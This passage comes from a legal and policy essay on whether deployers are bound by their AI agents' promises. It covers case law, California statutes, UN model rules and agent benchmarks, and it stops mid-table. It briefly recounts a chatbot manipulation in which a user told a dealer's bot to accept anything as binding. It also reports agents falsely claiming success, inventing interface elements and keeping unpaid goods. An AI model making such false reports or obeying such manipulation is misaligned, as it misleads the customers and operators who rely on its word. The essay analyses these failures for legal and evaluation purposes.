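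The two kinds of claim can also be worth different amounts. Suppose the shop's agent agrees to sell a £180 heater for £100, so the customer passes up one for £150 elsewhere, which then sells out. If the shop refuses to honor the price, contract damages would be £80, to put the customer where they would have been if the shop had kept its word. Damages for misrepresentation would be £30, because without the false statement the customer would have bought the £150 heater. Moffatt's award came to about what keeping the promise would have cost, because the tribunal used the reduced fare as the market value of the flights.

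The ruling also carries limited weight. The legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" whose analysis was rather superficial. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, but Moffatt used it a few weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may have been much simpler than today's agents. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (July 2026) still presented the ruling as the decision that made the legal risk of chatbot errors clear.

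Singapore's courts have ruled on contracts made entirely by programs, in a dispute over trades on the cryptocurrency platform Quoine. As Gilbert + Tobin recounts, the courts treated the trading programs as "mere machines" and asked what the programmer had known. They could do this because the programs were deterministic, meaning they did exactly what they were programmed to do. People who set up a language model cannot know in the same way what it will say, so the programmer's knowledge is less help in deciding what a shop meant by its agent's promise.

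### California's two rules

California has since barred the kind of argument that Rivers saw in Air Canada's case. In October 2025 the governor signed AB 316, which *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) calls a "simple but powerful guardrail". Under the law, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI and is sued over harm it allegedly caused may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

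The Senate committee found no case in which a defendant had won with the argument that the law now bars, and it cited *Moffatt* as a failed attempt. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the bill would also keep out relevant evidence about an AI system. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, allows defendants to raise any other defense and to present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was partly at fault.

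AB 316 doesn't turn an agent's promise into a contract. A customer in California who never got a refund the agent promised still has to prove every part of the claim, as Moffatt did.

The second rule, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deals with support agents' common promise to pass the customer to a person. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give customers a simple way to ask for a human during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to set an appointment within one business day. They also may not present a chatbot as human. A first violation can cost up to $5,000 and each later one up to $10,000.

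A large company whose agent cannot reach its staff, as was reportedly true of Meta's support agent, would have trouble meeting this rule. But the law protects only California residents, so it would not have helped Daniel Fisk Bennett in Washington state. It also exempts services with a free option, which probably includes a Facebook page. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, so a customer who never reaches a person can't sue under it. The law also doesn't cover whether the company must honor what its chatbot promised before the handover.

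### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

The main policy argument for binding deployers is that they can prevent false promises most easily. The shop chose the agent, decided which tools to connect and knows the refund limit, while the customer sees only a chat window. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and would hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards of conduct. Suing the program would deter nobody, so liability has to fall on someone who can change how it works.

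Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 promises a month, 20 of them false, and each false promise costs a customer £60 in wasted time and lost pay. For £200 a month, the shop could check drafts against its records and stop 18 of the 20. Alternatively, each customer could phone the shop to confirm, which would take about £2 worth of that customer's time.

| Who prevents the loss | Cost of prevention | Remaining loss | Total |
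|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £1,200 | £1,200 |
| The shop | £200 | £120 | £320 |
| The customers | £2,000 | £0 | £2,000 |

If customers bear their own losses, the shop won't adopt the cheapest solution, because it would be spending £200 to save other people's money. Customers won't phone to check either, because a £2 call costs more than the £1.20 they lose on average by trusting the agent. But if the shop has to pay for the losses, it can spend £200 to avoid paying £1,080.

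The California Senate committee made the same argument in general terms. It said the risk of liability gives companies a financial reason to test and monitor their systems, and that immunity discourages care and leaves injured people with losses they didn't cause.

The argument is weaker when the deployer is an individual like Robb. He could have watched Muse more closely, but then there would have been little point in using it. Meta could have protected every user by making Muse ask before giving out an address. A small shop is in a similar position if the fault lies in the model's training, which the shop can't change. Binding the shop still helps the customer, who doesn't have to work out which company caused the error. But it improves the model only if the shop can recover its losses from the developer or switch to a better product. AB 316 helps here because it applies to developers as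 well as deployers.

### Better agents or more disclaimers

Liability changes a company's behavior only if customers claim. Moffatt spent months emailing Air Canada and received a decision awarding him $812.02 15 months after the first flight. Most people would give up sooner. If only one in ten of the shop's disappointed customers recovered their £60, the £200 check would save the shop just £108 a month, so paying the claims would be cheaper. The check becomes worthwhile only when nearly one in five of these customers recovers the money.

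Some customers won't enforce a false promise, which is a reason to hold deployers to what their agents promised even when the promise is worth more than the customer lost. If each false promise was of a £180 refund and caused a £60 loss, and one in three customers enforced it, the shop would pay an average of £60 per false promise, the same as the loss. If every customer enforced it, the shop would pay three times the loss and might spend too much on checks or stop using the agent. Fines can also reach companies whose customers don't sue, and AB 1609 relies on them.

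A company can also respond to liability by writing a disclaimer, such as "Our assistant can make mistakes, and nothing it says is binding." This takes almost no effort and leaves the agent as unreliable as before. If courts enforce the disclaimer, customers again bear the losses, which they can't easily prevent.

*Moffatt* leaves open whether a disclaimer would protect a deployer. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers found that it had not proved this defense. A better-prepared airline might have proved it. AB 316 also leaves such defenses available. The Model Law lets the parties agree on how to attribute an agent's actions, but it leaves in place consumer protection law, which may invalidate an unfair term.

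Under the 1999 act, a customer who means to order one heater from an electronic agent but types 10 can cancel the order if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. A company can't disclaim this rule in its terms, but it can avoid it by adding a confirmation screen. According to the act's comments, the rule is meant to encourage such safeguards.

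The rule covers only customers' mistakes, but legislators could use the same design for an agent's false promises. A shop would have to honor its agent's commitments unless it had shown the customer a confirmation, based on the shop's own records, of what it would do and by when. This would give the shop a reason to build that confirmation step instead of writing a disclaimer.

There is some evidence of how companies react, but little of it concerns liability. After a single complaint, Air Canada was already planning to update its chatbot a year before it lost the case. Who Gives A Crap shut its agent down over incorrect subscription terms without a court order. Bad publicity and annoyed customers may be enough to make a well-known brand act, but they threaten a little-known company less.

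The response to AB 1609 is more encouraging. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys, which sell customer service software, are building handovers to a person into their AI products. Zendesk has also stopped charging for conversations that a human finishes. The companies may have wanted to do this anyway, since customers dislike being stuck with a chatbot. But a legal duty on large deployers gives their suppliers a reason to provide the handover, and small shops that use the same software could then use it too.

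Liability could also make agents less useful. The easiest way for a shop to avoid false promises is to have its agent promise nothing and tell everyone to phone. This protects the shop, but a customer with a broken heater still has to wait on hold to find out whether a repairer is coming on Thursday.

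## The view that some commitments should not bind

If a shop assistant types £18 instead of £180 on an invoice and the customer notices the mistake, the customer usually can't insist on paying £18. On this view, a deployer should have at least as much protection when an AI agent makes the same mistake.

The case for releasing a company from its agent's commitment is strongest when the other party has lost nothing. Ben spent only a few minutes typing to get $48,987 of credit with Andon Labs' vending agent. If companies had to honour such deals, people would go looking for them, and a message that tricks one shop's agent would probably work on every shop that runs the same model. The shops would then recover the money by charging ordinary customers more.

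Releasing a business from a commitment its AI agent made often moves a loss to someone else. If a shop doesn't have to pay a refund that its agent promised, the customer goes without the money. Contract law already has several grounds for release, and each puts the loss on different people.

### Output that nobody expected

The United Nations Model Law on Automated Contracting starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does. Article 8 is an exception. It stops the other party from relying on the system's action if two conditions are both met:

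1. The deployer could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the deployer did not expect it.

UNCITRAL's official guide explains that the first condition depends on what a reasonable deployer would have expected when the system acted. Relevant facts include the type of transaction, the customs of the trade and what the deployer had learned about its system. Article 8 covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but produce strange output. A deployer can use it to deny that a contract exists or includes a particular term, or to resist a claim for breach.

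The second condition protects honest customers. A customer can't see the shop's private £50 limit, so Article 8 would not release the shop from its agent's promise to refund a faulty £180 heater. If the agent promised £18,000 instead, the customer should realise something has gone wrong. If the shop also couldn't have expected that promise, the customer could not claim the £18,000 but could still claim for the faulty heater.

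The first condition may become harder to meet as people learn how agents fail. A deployer that has read about the Happy Hour can hardly call it unforeseeable when its own agent gives away credit. A customer who copied Ben's trick could cite the published reports as proof that the deployer should have expected it. Article 8 would then not help the deployer, but it leaves the ordinary law of mistake in place, which still might.

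Countries that adopt the Model Law can leave out Article 8. Some people who worked on the text thought existing law was enough and that a separate rule could interfere with it. The parties to a contract can also agree on a different rule. But under Article 10, a deployer can't escape a duty just because it used an automated system. For example, a shop that owes a customer a heater can't excuse itself by saying its scheduler failed.

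### Agents that act for consumers or businesses

Sometimes the deployer is the consumer. The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that proposes improvements to European law, published model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts with businesses on a consumer's behalf. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations.

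Suppose a consumer asks an assistant for one heater and it orders forty. If Article 22 applies, the consumer doesn't have to pay for forty heaters, but the seller may already have packed and shipped them. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised the question of fairness to traders at the webinar. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the project but warned that some of its rules might be too rigid and discourage innovation.

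The assistant's supplier is often best placed to prevent the loss, since the seller can't see the consumer's instructions and the consumer can't repair the software. Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to the assistant's planned actions, unless the consumer opts out. If an order for forty heaters gets through anyway, it would make sense for the supplier to pay the seller's costs. These rules would not have helped Matt Robb with his keyboard, because his buyer was another private person.

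Businesses can settle the matter in advance by contract. The Institute and UNCITRAL are working on model terms for them. The draft *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": actions outside the limits written in the contract, actions the parties could not reasonably have expected, and departures from the settings that the user chose in line with the contract. The first definition is the fairest to the other side, which can read the contract but not the user's settings.

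The draft also has four options for what happens next. The Institute has not yet approved any of them.

| Option | Effect on the deployer | Notice to the other party |
|---|---|---|
| A | Not bound | None required |
| B | May object, and both parties then decide whether to release it | Promptly |
| C | Not bound, but may choose to accept the deal | Promptly, whichever it chooses |
| D | Not bound if it gives notice, otherwise bound | Promptly |

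Option C could let a deployer gamble at the other party's expense. Suppose a shop's agent unexpectedly agrees to buy 100 heaters at £150 each. If the market price then rises to £170, the shop can accept the deal and gain £2,000. If it falls to £130, the shop can refuse, and the supplier has to sell the heaters for £2,000 less. Requiring prompt notice limits this by giving the shop less time to watch the market. Option D is clearer, because a shop that stays silent has to keep the deal.

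The European Union has not yet adopted special rules on unexpected output. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reported that the European Commission was considering whether to adopt the UN Model Law or use voluntary tools such as recommended contract terms. An expert group has been helping the Commission with the voluntary approach since July 2026. The Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* says the group will help to develop model terms and advice on choosing a system.

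The Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), this consumer law would deal with AI agents that act on people's behalf, among many other things. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Before the proposal came out, *Agentic AI and consumer protection*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warned that existing rules give little guidance on who should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong product.

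Cross-border trade adds another difficulty. Kern notes in *From Code to Consent* that the buyer's and seller's countries may treat the same unexpected message from an AI differently, so that it has no effect under one country's law but binds the deployer under the other's.

### Ether at 250 times the going rate

The law of mistake, which is much older than AI agents, was central to the Singapore case about trades on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked the program that brought in prices from other exchanges. As a result, it had almost no orders to trade ether for bitcoin.

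The trading firm B2C2 sold ether on the exchange through a program that normally based its prices on other traders' orders. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few orders to use. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

The shortage of orders also caused Quoine's software to classify some customers who had traded with borrowed money as unable to cover their loans. The software bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was now B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for roughly 3,092 bitcoin. At the going rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

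In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued before the Singapore Court of Appeal that the contracts were void because the buyers had believed they were trading at close to the market price. Such a mistake generally releases the mistaken party only if the other party knew about it or, in some cases, ought to have known. The court therefore had to determine what B2C2 knew about a sale that none of its staff had seen.

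According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, four of the five judges asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's price, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that mistake. They considered what he knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, whereas the trial judge had considered only what he knew when he wrote it.

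Boonen passed this test. According to Asia Law Network, he had not foreseen the chain of events, and he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that the trades resulted from a fundamental error. The price was 250 times the going rate, so anyone who knew the market would have realised that. On this approach, B2C2 would have lost its windfall, and Quoine would not have had to pay for a reversal that put everyone back where they had started. Under the majority's approach, the loss fell on the company whose software had failed, which gave Quoine a strong reason to be more careful.

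Mance's approach works better for AI agents. Suppose a customer's agent is looking for a cheap heater and finds that a shop's agent has priced one at £1.80. The customer's agent writes in its reasoning, "This is probably an error, so I should buy quickly," and orders twenty. The customer is asleep and the model's developer has never heard of the shop, so a court that considered only what they knew would let the customer keep the heaters. Under Mance's approach, the court would ask what a reasonable buyer would have seen and release the shop from the sale, and it could use the agent's reasoning as evidence.

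### A truck for a dollar and a car for $27,162.79

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything he said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then offered $1 for a new Tahoe, an SUV that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and the chatbot accepted. The dealer did not hand over a Tahoe, and Bakke does not seem to have lost anything as a result.

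American courts would probably not find a contract here. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a man tried to claim a Harrier fighter jet that PepsiCo had jokingly offered for seven million Pepsi points in a television advertisement. The court held that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. Bakke had even less reason to take the chatbot's offer seriously, because he had written its lines himself.

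In the other case, the price was believable. In 2026 Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his 2021 BMW X3, which needed major repairs. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him an offer of C$27,162.79, exactly enough to pay off his car loan. Giacomelli asked for C$28,500. Quinn replied that this seemed reasonable and that the team would consider it, then wrote, "Let's lock in today at 3:30."

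A sales representative then phoned to say that Quinn was an AI chatbot and had made a mistake. The dealer would pay only C$20,000, which would have left Giacomelli more than C$7,000 short of paying off his loan. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that the dealer agreed to honour the first offer after the Canadian broadcaster CBC contacted the dealer. The sales manager said that an employee's miscommunication had led Quinn to mistake the loan balance for the buy-back price. Quinn was only supposed to relay offers from staff.

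Giacomelli had no obvious reason to doubt the price. A seller who still owes money on a car would naturally discuss his loan balance with the dealer, so a price that matched it need not have seemed suspicious at the time, even if it might in hindsight. He also apparently thought he was dealing with a person. The dealer knew where the number had come from and could have checked it before Quinn sent it.

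His legal claim was weaker than his moral one, though, because of an ordinary rule of contract law. In common-law countries such as Canada, a counteroffer normally ends the original offer. Giacomelli may have given up the right to accept C$27,162.79 when he asked for C$28,500. Quinn had only said that the team would consider the higher figure. No court ruled on the question because the dealer gave way.

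The table applies Article 8's two conditions to these cases and two earlier ones. Neither Canada nor the United States uses Article 8, so the results show only how such a rule would work.

| Promise | Could the deployer have expected it? | Should the other party have known it was unexpected? | Release under Article 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £180 refund despite a private £50 limit | Probably | No | No |
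| $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | Arguable | Yes | Perhaps |
| Tahoe for $1 | Probably not in 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| C$27,162.79 for the BMW | Probably, since staff can enter a wrong figure | No | No |

In the two cases where release is possible, the customer would lose only a windfall, whereas in the other two they could lose money they had good reason to count on.

### Impossible from the start

A deployer might also ask for release because its agent promised something that nobody could have done. Lawyers call this initial impossibility if the obstacle existed when the agent made the promise. Roman lawyers held that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, and for most of the twentieth century German law treated contracts to do the impossible as void.

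Many legal systems have since moved away from that rule. An intergovernmental body wrote the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of contract rules that businesses can choose for international deals. Under Article 3.1.3, a contract is not invalid merely because it was impossible to perform when the parties made it. A court can't order the impossible, but it can award damages unless the party that failed to perform has an excuse. The main excuse is an obstacle beyond that party's control that it could not reasonably have been expected to take into account.

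Since 2002, section 311a of the German Civil Code has treated a contract as valid even if performance was already impossible when the contract was made. The other party can claim damages in place of the performance or recover wasted expenses. The promiser is not liable for these if it did not know of the obstacle and was not responsible for its ignorance.

Suppose a customer has paid £180 for a heater that the agent promised for Thursday, but the manufacturer had already scrapped every unit of that model. An equally good heater costs £210 elsewhere. If the contract is void, the customer gets £180 back and has to pay the extra £30. If it is valid and the shop has no excuse, the shop owes the £30 as well.

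In *McRae v Commonwealth Disposals Commission*, a well-known 1951 case in the High Court of Australia, a government body had sold the wreck of an oil tanker on a reef. The buyers fitted out a salvage expedition and found neither the tanker nor the reef. The court held that the seller had promised that the tanker existed, so the buyers recovered the price and the cost of their wasted expedition. An agent that invents a product and sells it has done much the same thing, and on this reasoning its deployer should pay.

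The American rule starts from the opposite position. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of contract law that US courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 266, a party has no duty to perform if performance was already impracticable when the parties made the contract. This applies only if that party was not at fault and had no reason to know of the obstacle, and if the parties made the contract on the basic assumption that no such obstacle existed.

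The German and American rules would often give the same result, since both depend on what the deployer knew or should have known. Suppose a fire destroys the last heater of a discontinued model an hour before the agent sells it, and nobody could have told the shop in time. The shop would probably owe no damages under either rule. The customer would get a refund but bear the extra cost of another heater. If the heater had burned a week earlier and the shop had not updated its stock database, the shop would have to pay damages.

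### A promise to appear in person

Claudius could not have delivered goods in person, as it offered to, but its deployer would have owed the delivery and could have sent someone. The Restatement's official comments distinguish "the thing cannot be done" from "I cannot do it". Ordinarily, only the first releases a party from its contract. A builder with a broken leg still has to get the roof finished if the contract lets someone else do the work.

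As a result, the law of impossibility does not cover most of the things an agent is unable to do. In the table, the shop owes the performance, as it would in Singh's notation.

| What the agent lacks | Can the shop still perform? | Likely result if there is a contract |
|---|---|---|
| A body | Yes, by sending a courier | The shop must deliver |
| A refund tool | Yes, staff can make the payment | The shop must pay |
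| A later turn | Yes, staff can call the customer back | The shop must call |
| Stock | Yes, if another supplier sells the heater | The shop must buy one or pay damages |
| Authority | Yes, a manager can approve the refund | The shop must pay if the promise counts as its own |
| A lawful way to do it | No | Usually no duty to perform |

The wording of a promise could still make personal attendance essential. Suppose a customer chatting with an agent called Alex believes that Alex is a heating engineer. If Alex promises to inspect the boiler on Thursday, the customer wants an engineer, and the shop can send one. But if Alex promises to come to a party because the customer wants to meet Alex, nobody can keep the promise, since no substitute would be acceptable.

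Even then, the shop would have trouble escaping liability. It knew from the start that its agent had no body, so it could not use the excuse in section 311a or meet the conditions of section 266. The damages would usually be small, perhaps the price of a train ticket. A customer who knew that Alex was a computer program might get nothing, because a reasonable person would not have taken the offer literally. Most of Claudius's customers worked for Anthropic and knew that Claudius was a program.

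### Promises the law forbids

A court generally won't order anyone to break the law, and it usually won't award damages against someone for refusing to. If it did, people could use the courts to profit from forbidden deals, and the ban would deter fewer such deals. When a forbidden deal collapses, whoever has lost money therefore tends to bear the loss. This can be harsh on someone who has already paid, so courts make exceptions.

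The onion contract that Seymour Cash proposed in Anthropic's shop is an example. Cash cancelled the deal because of the Onion Futures Act. The Act's text is about sales for future delivery made on, or under the rules of, a "board of trade" (an organised exchange), so a lawyer might argue that it doesn't cover a private agreement in an office. But suppose the ban does apply and Cash had not cancelled.

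The agreed price was $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds. If onions cost $0.90 in January, the shop would owe the engineer $100, but a court would probably refuse to enforce the debt. If they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60, which the shop couldn't collect either. Each party would lose the protection it had bargained for, but neither would have to pay the other.

The engineer might claim to have been innocently ignorant of the law. That is usually no excuse, but section 180 of the Restatement makes an exception for "legislation of a minor character". A person who was excusably ignorant of such a law can claim damages from a party whose ignorance was not excusable. An obscure statute about onions may well qualify. It would be harder to show that a snack shop should have known the law better than the engineer who suggested the deal. A restaurant that made the same agreement with a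 professional onion dealer's agent would have a much better claim.

If the engineer had paid a deposit, the engineer's best claim would be to get it back. Courts are more willing to order repayment than to enforce an illegal bargain, because repayment undoes the deal. In *Patel v Mirza* (2016), the UK Supreme Court allowed a man to recover £620,000 that he had paid for an illegal scheme to bet on shares using inside information. The scheme never went ahead.

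An innocent customer may recover more if the other side took responsibility for making the deal lawful. In the English case *Strongman v Sincock* (1955), an architect told builders that he would get the licences their work required. He got too few of them, then refused to pay for the unlicensed work because it was illegal. The builders could not enforce the building contract, but they won damages for his broken promise to get the licences.

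A shop's agent may similarly assure a customer that a heater "meets all current safety rules" when a regulator has ordered it off the market. The customer can't demand the banned heater but has a good claim to a refund, and perhaps to the extra cost of a lawful one. The shop is much better placed than its customers to read recall notices.

Some laws make one party's promise illegal in order to protect the other. Claudius offered an employee a security job at a wage below the legal minimum. If that offer had bound Anthropic and the employee had done the work, the company would still have had to pay, and the employee could have claimed the minimum wage.

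### Release for careless deployers

The main objection to release is that it rewards careless companies. If a dealer can withdraw any offer that turns out to be too generous, it has little reason to check what its chatbot tells people. It could also keep the errors in its own favour, because customers are less likely to notice those.

The rules above partly answer this objection. A dealer that never checks its chatbot's figures could have expected an error, so it cannot rely on Article 8. A shop that had reason to know its warehouse was empty cannot rely on Section 266. A deployer also cannot protect itself by avoiding information about its agent, because the standard is what a reasonable deployer would have known.

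These conditions are hard to apply because the deployer holds the evidence. Giacomelli could not have found out on his own how Quinn arrived at its price. Article 8 also does not specify who has to prove what. If a deployer wants to be released, it should have to produce the agent's records and show how the mistake happened. A deployer that kept no records would then have to honour the promise.

Courts can also release a deployer from the bargain but make it pay for the harm. Section 122 of the German Civil Code already does this for some ordinary mistakes. A person who gets out of a contract because of their own mistake must compensate the other party for having relied on it. The compensation can't exceed what the contract was worth to the other party, and a party who knew or should have known about the mistake gets nothing. A German court might not accept every error by an AI agent as grounds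 for getting out of a contract, but legislators could copy the remedy.

Suppose Giacomelli had accepted Quinn's offer and then turned down C$23,000 from another dealer, who bought a different car. The second offer is invented to show how the rules differ.

| Rule | Giacomelli receives | Cost to BMW Toronto above its C$20,000 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the promise | C$27,162.79 | C$7,162.79 |
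| Release the dealer | C$20,000 | Nothing |
| Release with compensation | C$23,000 | C$3,000 |

Under the third rule, the dealer pays exactly for the harm its chatbot caused, so it has a reason to spend up to that amount on preventing the mistake. Bakke would get nothing for the Tahoe and Ben nothing for his credit, because neither relied on a promise he could believe.

But many customers won't claim, so a dealer that has to pay only for the harm may still find mistakes cheaper than checks. This is a reason to hold deployers to offers like Quinn's, which a customer had every reason to believe, and to release them with compensation only when the price should have made the customer hesitate but did not make the mistake obvious.

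## How to test whether an agent's commitments can be relied on

Before an agent talks to customers, a deployer that may have to pay for the agent's false promises will want to know how many to expect. Most tests developers use to compare agents measure how many tasks an agent completes. Some include requests that the agent can't fulfil, and a few track what happens later, but tests that do both are hard to find.

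### Impossible tasks on a computer

OSWorld is a set of 369 tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. About 30 of them require something the software can't do, and an agent passes these only by reporting that the task is infeasible. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0%, according to a table in R&D World (2026). This score is weak evidence of how it handles the impossible tasks, because an agent could fail every one of them and still score about 92%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that OSWorld's tasks never vary. Testers therefore can't use OSWorld to compare how an agent handles the same request with and without the missing feature.

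The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. New messages can arrive while the agent works, and a simulated user answers its questions. Both features would suit a test of promises. For example, a message could report that a courier has cancelled after a shop's agent promised a delivery. But the developers removed tasks that proved infeasible, which such a test would also need. The best agent in the June 2026 paper, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and often guessed when it should have asked the user. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 41.7%, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026).

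Many published scores also give credit for unfinished work. Steel.dev, which tracks results, lists 68.3% for Claude Opus 5 when partial work counts and 31.4% when only complete tasks do. The lower figure matters for promises, because an agent that finds the order and fills in the refund form but never submits it has done most of the work without getting the customer a refund.

Other studies focus on impossible requests. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asks for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, though YouTube dates from 2005. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling. The agents in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) could report that a task was infeasible or message the user, but they often invented buttons or reported success too early. A test with only impossible requests can't detect excessive caution, because an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

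### When to decline to use a tool

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, test whether a model can choose correctly between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and admitting that its tools aren't enough. The test is multiple-choice, so the model only has to pick the honest reply, not write it. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025), the model answers "Yes", "No" or "IDK" (I don't know) before it attempts a query.

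Cheng and colleagues also had models judge each task before starting it. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.8% of the impossible tasks taken from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls. When Qwen3.5-122B planned each task and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out, the pair wrongly went ahead with only 2.6% of all the impossible tasks, compared with 57.8% and 24.3% when each model worked alone. Separate planning may have helped because a planner has to list what a task requires, which exposes the missing tool.

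Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which a model gave the right answer even though an essential tool was missing. In 91 of them, the model had written the answer without calling any of the tools it needed. The models may have memorised these answers, since the tasks came from public datasets. A test of an agent's commitments therefore needs requests that models have not seen in training.

These tests also tell the model to consider whether it can do the task, which customers rarely do.

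### Promises in a single reply

*Empty Commitments* has the existing test closest to what a shop needs. Each of its 293 requests is for something to happen later, such as a reminder or a call from a colleague. The agents ran in five set-ups: one with no tools, one with basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and three that each added one ability to the basic tools. A reply failed if it promised something impossible, promised something possible without making the necessary tool call, or falsely reported that the action was done. The table shows the average failure rate of four small open models playing a general assistant.

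| Set-up | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and memory | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and tickets to staff | 23.7% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies without tools, so stronger models may have largely stopped making promises they cannot keep when someone asks once, politely. But GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. People who labelled a sample of the small models' replies found that it had caught 92% of the failures, but that about three in ten of the replies it marked as failures were acceptable. After allowing for these false alarms, the small models' failure rate without tools would still be at least 31.5%.

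Each trial ends when the agent finishes its first reply. When GPT-6.1 Sol had a scheduler, it often asked a question before acting, so those trials don't show what it would have promised next. The test also checks only whether the agent called a suitable tool, so an agent that promises a reminder at 9 am but schedules it for 9 pm would pass.

Two other tests, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, check whether an agent later acts on an intention. *Empty Commitments* notes that both assume the agent will still be running when it is time to act. *NeuroState-Bench* (2026) scores agents on "commitment integrity", but this measures whether their answers stay consistent with a task's facts and constraints, not whether they keep promises to customers.

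### Customer service and business simulations

The best-known simulations of customer service are tau-bench and its successors. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or an order, and the agent has tools and a written company policy. Afterwards, the software compares the company's database with the correct final state and checks whether the agent told the customer certain facts, such as the price (*Counsel*, 2026). In tau2-bench, the later version, Kang and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the agent must make a change from those in which the policy requires it to refuse. The simulation therefore tests whether an agent respects the limits of its authority.

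The nine models that Cheng and colleagues tested completed only 12% to 26% of the original tau-bench tasks. Some failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, reports that tau-bench still contains some unsolvable tasks and combines scores in a way that overstates how well some models perform. An agent that honestly declines an unsolvable task may get no credit.

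These simulations are graded when the conversation ends, so they can't show whether a promise comes true. Suppose the policy forbids a refund and the agent writes, "You'll have your money by Friday," but leaves the database unchanged. The database is correct, so the agent fails only if the task's author included a check for that sentence.

Vending-Bench 2 runs long enough for an agent's commitments to fall due. Deliveries fail and customers demand refunds during its simulated year, but the headline score is only the final bank balance, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes. A broken promise therefore lowers the score only if it costs the agent money. An agent that withholds a promised $3.50 refund is $3.50 better off unless the customer stops buying. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks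 a strong human strategy could earn. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol came second even though it kept goods it had not paid for.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* uses real money and real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. The rules required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Some businesses had a deadline in their name, such as Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503, and Translated by Tomorrow, which made one sale and lost $104.

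All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, but it made no sales and so had no orders to deliver. The other agents made too few sales to show how reliably they delivered.

### A test in matched pairs

A better test would include impossible requests and run until the deadline. In one possible design, which is not an existing benchmark, a simulated customer sends the same request, word for word, to two versions of a shop that differ in one ability.

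| Ability | Request | Feasible version | Infeasible version |
|---|---|---|---|
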